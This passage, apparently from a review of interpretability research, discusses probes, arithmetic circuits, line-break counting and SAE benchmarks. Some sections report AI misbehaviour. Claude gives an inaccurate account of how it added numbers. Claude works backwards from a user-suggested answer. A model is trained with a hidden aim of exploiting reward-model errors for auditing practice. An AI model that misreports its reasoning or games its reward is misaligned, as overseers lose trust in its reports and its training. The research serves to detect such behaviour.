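Garg's text baseline was close to chance on most topics when it was trained and tested on the same kind of statement. But it reached 0.99 and 0.97 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, so a probe can score well on such statements without using the model's knowledge.

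Testing on a new topic removes these shortcuts. After training on the statements about numbers, the baseline scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, where guessing gives 0.5. The published probes, trained and tested on the same topics, scored 0.97. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information about truth that doesn't depend on the topic or the wording.

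But other moves failed:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text baseline | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

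A score of 0.07 means the probe got nearly every answer the wrong way round. It may have learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Similarly, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" could learn to detect whether the city and country belong together. It would then give the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France".

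The probes in the first two rows worked because their training data ruled out these simpler variables. A direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may track a simpler variable instead of truth, so it needs testing on statements where the two differ. People can easily build such tests because they know which statements are true.

### Users written to reveal themselves

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes, so they knew the label for each conversation in advance.

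| Attribute | Text baseline | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Garg's baseline, a simple classifier that counts words and short strings, does about as well as the probes, even when it sees only the user's side of the conversation. The model that played the user wrote whatever would make the user's age or education obvious, so the probes had almost no room to do better. Part of the baseline's success also came from that model's writing style. When Garg trained the baseline on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

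These results show that the conversations can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user. Garg recommends data in which the wording alone doesn't reveal the attribute. The attribute must still be possible to infer, so suitable conversations would contain clues that take outside knowledge to interpret. For example, a user might mention being ten when the first *Star Wars* film came out. Counting words would help little, but a model that has learned the film's release year could work out the user's age.

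### Adding numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition has the most reliable ground truth of all, and researchers still disagree about how language models do it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers then looked at the activations for each number and found that a short formula described them well. It combines the number itself with its position on four circles:

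*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

*T* is the period, the number of steps it takes to go once round the circle. The researchers call the whole structure a helix because a point that goes round a circle while also moving along a line traces the shape of a spiral staircase.

On their account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59:

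| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is close to 95 or 195 |

As in modular addition, several circles separate neighbouring answers better than one does, because 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on the largest circle. The straight part of the helix can separate 95 from 195.

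To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran each model on a different sum, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied the complete activations. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

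When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine-dimensional summary raised it by 6.65. The activations must therefore contain something besides the helix that matters for multiplication.

Patching also showed where each step happens in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about both numbers to the end of the sum. Perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 turn this into a helix for the answer, and later perceptrons convert that helix into a score for each possible answer.

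Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model multiplies coordinates, as Clock requires. But the Pizza networks reached the angle of a sum without that multiplication, and a language model might use their method or another. The researchers also accept that the model could use Clock alongside other methods. The helix for the answer had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

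### Adding numbers with many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models use a large collection of simple rules rather than a single algorithm.

Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the score of 158, which ends up the highest.

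The researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the sums that activate each neuron with the sums that each rule applies to. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one of their rules.

They also removed neurons from the model, which had been getting about 95% of the test sums right. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. In a second experiment, they chose a single sum, worked out which rules should apply to it and removed neurons that follow those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The rules therefore describe some of what the neurons do, as well as when they are active.

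The model's mistakes were less informative. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the sums the model got wrong had too few relevant neurons, but these sums had slightly more than the ones it got right. In total, though, the neurons contributed a little less to the correct answer when the model got the sum wrong.

People also wrote the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the neurons and that a method without this bias might group the neurons differently.

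### Whether the two accounts conflict

A neuron that is active whenever an answer ends in 5 fits both descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues would say that it follows a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads one position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When these waves replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75% of its performance. A neuron for answers from 150 to 180 fits the helix less neatly, because a wave with period 100 has the same values from 50 to 80. The neuron would also need the straight part of the helix to distinguish the two ranges.

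The Othello network raised the same problem, since a systematic method can look like a long list of rules when researchers examine one neuron at a time. The accounts differ most on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Suppose a neuron in that step stores a rule for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Silencing it should harm 36 + 59 and 26 + 49 but spare 32 + 63, even though 32 + 63 and 36 + 59 both equal 95. If the neuron instead carries part of a wave, the damage should spread smoothly over many combinations of digits. Researchers could make this prediction for every neuron in layers 14 to 18 before silencing any.

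### How Claude adds and how it explains its sums

Anthropic's researchers found features much like that rule in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Claude works out the size of the answer and its last digit separately:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92.
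2. Other features respond to the last digits. They activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates another for a sum ending in 5.
3. Both results raise the score of 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which Claude predicted correctly. The researchers then replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should now end in 8, and Claude predicted 1998.

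This is as good a test as editing a disc on the Othello board. The researchers could use arithmetic to work out in advance what the edit should do, and the edit had that effect in a kind of text they hadn't used to find the feature.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method schools teach, but the circuit contained no sign of carrying. They traced the circuit again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features. The tracing method misses some of what happens in the model, so it can't rule out carrying. A simpler explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and separately learned to add by predicting numbers in text.

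Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 matched domain ground truth because it described a correct way to add them, but Claude had apparently used a different method.

### Counting characters in a line

Some text, such as old emails and scanned court rulings, is wrapped at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to keep track of the line's length, although its input is numbered tokens and not an image of the page. If the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42, so the line has to break before "fathers".

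In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the exact character count at every word. By the third line, Claude had usually inferred the line width and predicted the breaks correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters in the current line form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. A curve like this keeps neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and needs far fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every count. A linear probe could still read the count with an *R*² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding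 from this that Claude stores the count along a single direction.

Two experiments tested the curve. In the first, removing the six dimensions that contain it made Claude's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The second used a text whose last line had 42 characters, and replaced the part of the activations that carries the count with the average for other counts. Claude's prediction of a line break changed with the new count, and editing only the six dimensions was enough to cause this change.

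The study also describes the operations that use the count. Claude has a similar curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a particular number of characters is left. One head might respond most strongly when five characters are left and another when fifteen are, and together they give a good estimate of the remaining space. Claude then compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write.

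Gurnee and colleagues' result is one of the few on language models that come with a known variable, a description of its geometry, interventions and an account of the steps in the computation. But they made little progress at first, when they tried probing and patching without looking at features, because they were training probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly. The correct values were available for all of these quantities, so having ground truth didn't help the researchers choose which one to look for.

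The geometry may also differ between models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an informal draft, repeats part of the study on open models including Llama 3.1 8B and disputes part of Anthropic's account.

### Goals, beliefs and intent

Language models therefore have a great deal of external ground truth, but not for the variables that matter most to someone judging a model's aims.

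Suppose a model that helps to sell used cars tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident, but the records show that it has. Researchers might also use a probe for truth that works on new topics to find that the model's activations represent the statement as false, and an intervention to show that the model uses this information. They would still not know whether the model was trying to mislead the customer, because no record exists of what it was trying to do. It might have been following an instruction or imitating the usual wording of car advertisements.

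The obvious substitutes are all weak. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and use its replies as examples of deception, but a probe could then score well by detecting the instruction in the text, which is the same problem as with the invented users. They can ask the model about its aims, but Claude's account of its own addition was wrong even though it had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. They can infer a goal from behaviour, but that would have misled them about the Sokoban agent, which usually took the shorter route without any sign of comparing lengths.

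Narrower questions about honesty do have checkable answers. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiplying by 5 as the last step. They also told it that someone had already worked out a final answer of 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer exactly 4, and the circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5, Claude's reply moved away from 0.8. The researchers had written the hint themselves, so they knew what Claude had been told and could test whether its reasoning depended on it. The experiment supports a claim about what caused one answer, which is much weaker than a claim about a lasting aim.

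Garg's 2026 results strengthen some claims about language models and weaken others, and the same method could help with future probes for deception. It needs only the texts, the labels and how the researchers split them, so outsiders can calculate a floor without access to the model. The method can't supply the labels. Researchers can get labels for a goal only by putting that goal in the model themselves, for instance by training it to have a hidden aim.

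## Whether known domains deserve more confidence than language

A label that anyone can check against Swiss-Prot is probably more trustworthy than a label like "flattery". It is less clear whether claims about what a network does with the labelled feature are also more trustworthy.

### What a known domain adds

In proteins, games and arithmetic, the labels exist before the analysis. A curator marks a zinc-binding site without reference to a network's features, whereas someone who names a feature from its strongest examples can pick whichever word fits them best. Researchers still choose which labels to compare and what score counts as a match, but they can't change the labels themselves. Labels that a language model writes afterwards, such as GPT-5's descriptions of protein features, lack this advantage.

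Games also allow exact counterfactuals. If researchers flip one disc in the Othello network's internal representation of the board, the rules determine which moves should become legal and which should stop being legal. The effects of few edits to a language model can be predicted so completely. Raising a "flattery" feature should make a reply more flattering, but nobody can list the sentences that should result.

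In biology, people can test a prediction in the laboratory. Hu and colleagues distinguish learning how a model works from using it to learn about the world, and for the second purpose they ask for predictions that people can test without the model. But as with the Nudix box missing from Swiss-Prot, a correct prediction gives us more information about the protein than about the network.

Finally, many networks trained on games and arithmetic are small enough to study in full. Researchers can run a modular-addition network on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. But the domain doesn't determine a network's size. Some protein models have billions of weights, and a tiny network could learn a fragment of English. Part of the confidence people place in games and arithmetic therefore comes from the size of the networks rather than from ground truth.

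### Features that match and features that don't

The main objection is that the rules of chess or the biology of proteins are not facts about a network. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may use computations unlike those that generated its training data, so the two can't be assumed to correspond. Recognizing a familiar concept can even lead people to overlook an unfamiliar computation. Someone who finds numbers arranged on a circle has an obvious explanation and might never look for the Pizza algorithm.

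Selective reporting makes the correspondence look closer than it is. Studies tend to describe the features that match best, and these are often a minority, as they were for InterPLM and RumiFold. The other features might be noise, respond to something biologists haven't described, or contribute most to the model's predictions.

Removing all the matched features, and separately all the unmatched ones, can show how much a protein model relies on each group. If, for example, removing the matched features raises the loss by 0.2 and removing the unmatched ones raises it by 0.6, then known biology describes the smaller part of what the model relies on, however high the individual matches scored. The two increases need not add up to the increase from removing both groups together, because features can compensate for one another.

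Researchers can also retrain the SAE and check whether the matched features reappear. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained SAEs may contain different individual features even though each SAE's features together cover much the same directions. Researchers can also fix the list of concepts in advance and report every result, including concepts that no feature matched. Otherwise readers can't tell whether ten good matches came from a list of twelve concepts or a thousand.

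### What language offers in return

Interventions are easy to run on both language models and protein models, but their results are much easier to check in language because people can read the output. When Anthropic's researchers edited one addition feature and Claude changed a journal's year to 1998, anyone could see that the answer had changed as predicted. A protein model's output is a string of amino acids, and even an expert usually can't tell by looking whether the protein would work.

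Many teams also study the same open language models. Two groups examined addition in GPT-J and explained it differently, and outsiders can test both explanations on the same weights. The original Othello network has had similar scrutiny, so open language models have this advantage mainly over biology. The advantage doesn't extend to Claude, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect.

Readable output matters most for concepts that nobody thought of beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are useful for finding such concepts even if they are poor at detecting known ones. In an evaluation they discuss, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction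 can't contain more information than the activations it copies. But an SAE can produce a list of concepts that researchers can search, for example to find those that predict which headlines people click on.

If Peng and colleagues are right, tests against domain labels measure SAEs on the task they do worst. But an unanticipated concept has no label to check it against, so validating it depends even more on causal tests.

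### Trusting a method because it worked elsewhere

Known domains might still help indirectly. If a method finds the right answer wherever people know it, perhaps they can trust the method on language models, where they usually don't know the answer.

The argument needs two premises: that the method passes such tests, and that the tests resemble language models in the ways that affect the method. If the tests are easier than the real task, a failure is more informative than a success. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being reliable on language models, and that a reliable method would pass an easy test 95% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. Passing raises the probability that the method is reliable from 50% to only 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%.

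### Sparse autoencoders on game boards

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* is the 2024 study that scored SAEs against chess and Othello boards. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and checked their features against every combination of piece and square, which gives 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. They used two scores:

- *Coverage* takes the feature that best detects each property, measures its F1, and averages these values over all properties.
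- *Board reconstruction* uses only features that are right about a piece at least 95% of the time when they are active. It fills in the board from them and compares the result with the true board in new games.

| Game and score | Linear probe | Best SAE, trained network | Best SAE, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
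| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

SAEs can reconstruct a board well and still have low coverage if they divide one fact among several features. For example, three features might each detect a knight on f3 in a different third of the positions where it stands there. Together they detect the knight every time, but each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5.

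In Othello, the division probably comes from the SAE, not the network. Editing a single direction per square is enough to change the predicted moves correctly, so the network seems to have a more unified representation than the SAE found.

The scores can reveal differences that the usual measures miss. SAEs with 8,192 features did no better than those with 4,096 on sparsity or on how well the network ran with their reconstructions, but they scored higher against the boards. But neither score reflects the number of unmatched features. Adding a thousand meaningless features to a dictionary can't lower its coverage, because only the best feature for each property counts. The researchers report that many of their features reflected surface properties, such as the presence of a particular token, and they acknowledge that the scores depend on which properties they thought to include.

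### Sparse autoencoders on invented features

Even in chess, researchers know the board but not the features the network uses. With artificial activations they know both, because they choose the directions and add them up themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues ran an easier version of the test described earlier, in which all 3,200 directions were equally common. TopK, a type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In the harder test, TopK recovered only 43%, so someone who had run only the easier test would have concluded that TopK had solved the problem.

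In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more like a language model's. They packed 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, let some features occur together more often than chance, and arranged about two thirds of them in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could be active only if "dog" was. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each of its features was used to detect the true feature it most resembled. Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

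The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of any type but was a poor detector. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while the features it learned became less accurate. It was using the overlap between directions without learning the directions.

These results weaken the common defence that SAEs do badly on language models because real features may not be directions, since every feature here was a direction by construction. Small dictionaries do not explain all the failures either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 entries for 16,384 features because real dictionaries are probably smaller than the number of features in a language model. But Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of exactly the right size, and most types still failed.

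SAEs can do worse in harder cases. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features occur only with others, to see when an SAE would merge them. None of the SAEs recovered the whole dictionary or merged the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the best match for a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 (1 means the same direction), below the 0.95 Plascencia required. The SAEs also used about ten times too many features at once. The experiment covered ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might do better.

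*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that SAEs generally recover all the true features only if very few of them are active at a time.

### Networks with a known program or circuit

The tests on artificial activations check whether a method finds the right features. To check whether the method finds the right algorithm, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know.

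Tracr's compiled networks meet that need, but they look unnatural because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by learning to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training objective was for the compressed network to give the right answer and match the original's output at every layer.

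One of their programs sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 7, 2, 5, two numbers are smaller than 7, so 7 goes third. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those of the compiled network. The compiled network marks each number's target position with a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training changed how the network worked, so the program no longer described it exactly.

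InterpBench trains ordinary-looking networks to follow a chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues made the same swap of intermediate values in both the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs disagreed. Parts outside the intended circuit could still influence the answer, so they also swapped the activations of those parts and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 networks, most based on Tracr programs.

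They used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, clearly beat subnetwork probing on single components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, with a *p*-value of about 0.0004. An earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two methods was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates a connection's importance from how the output responds to tiny changes, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

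Even the known circuit is not completely certain. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of parts outside it with averages had no effect, but that setting them to zero sometimes did. Zeroing is an unreliable test, as the section on interventions explained, but they accept that the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true".

### A language model with a planted aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a language model that researchers gave a hidden aim so that teams who didn't know the aim could practise looking for it.

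The aim concerned reward models, networks that score a chat model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models make, such as giving undeserved high scores, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that the model then did whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. This is evidence that the training produced a general aim and not just separate habits.

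Researchers can use the training record to mark an auditor's answer right or wrong, which is impossible for a model whose aims nobody chose. But the record can't show which activations carry the aim. An auditor could name the aim correctly from the model's replies alone, and that success wouldn't validate any claim about the model's features. To test an interpretability method, researchers would have to compare auditors who have the method with equally skilled auditors who don't.

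### Whether success carries over

Most researchers who build these tests describe them as easier than the real task. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", because a method might exploit the networks' tidiness. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They see little hope for an SAE on a real language model if it fails when every feature is a direction.

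But artificial networks can also be harder to analyze than natural ones in some respects. Attribution patching relies on gradients, which measure responses to tiny changes, and the long training in InterpBench left them very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this explains the method's poor scores. The method might do better on a language model.

Othello may also be a harder test of SAEs than language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined an Othello network with 128 activations per layer. In some layers, the number of SAE features active at once approached 128. A comparable dictionary for a language model had only 10 to 20 active features in a layer with 512 activations. If SAEs need very sparse features, they could do poorly on Othello boards but better on text.

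The best evidence that a test's results will transfer to natural networks is that the test reproduces what researchers have already seen in them. InterpBench's weights are distributed much like those of naturally trained networks, and its networks respond more like natural ones than compiled networks do when the parts that ACDC rejects are removed. The artificial data in SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns known from language models. In both settings, for example, supervised probes outperform SAEs, and the SAEs with the best features don't have the best reconstruction.

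But the same symptoms can have different causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are related, and that real networks may contain phenomena they haven't thought to include. Their data contains no curved structures like the one Claude uses to count characters. InterpBench's networks each perform only one task, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on them because the networks have too few features. An aim that researchers planted may also be stored more neatly than one that emerged by itself, although this is a guess.

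These tests are therefore better for rejecting or comparing methods than for certifying one. A more direct check is to test a method on the language model itself. If the method can find what the model represents, it should at least find the sums, dates and character counts that people can verify in that model. This avoids extrapolating from a small network to a large one, but it still requires extrapolating from counting characters to having a goal.

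### The six domains compared

The last column gives the strongest claim in each domain that the evidence supports for at least one network. Other networks and claims in the same domain often have much weaker support.

| Domain | Kind of ground truth | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Curated records and laboratory experiments | The network uses certain features, with part of a circuit traced in two proteins |
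| Single cells | Databases of gene regulation and experiments that switch genes on or off | Known regulation is partly decodable, but its use in predictions is not established |
| Games | Exact rules and positions | The network runs a largely identified planning algorithm, in Sokoban |
| Arithmetic | Exact calculation | The network averages points and doubles the angle, in some small networks |
| Vision | Labelled photographs and drawings made to order | Units combine lines into curves by known steps, in one small circuit |
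| Language | Calculations, records and agreed labels, or a planted aim | The network uses a known variable through partly described steps, in narrow tasks such as line breaking |
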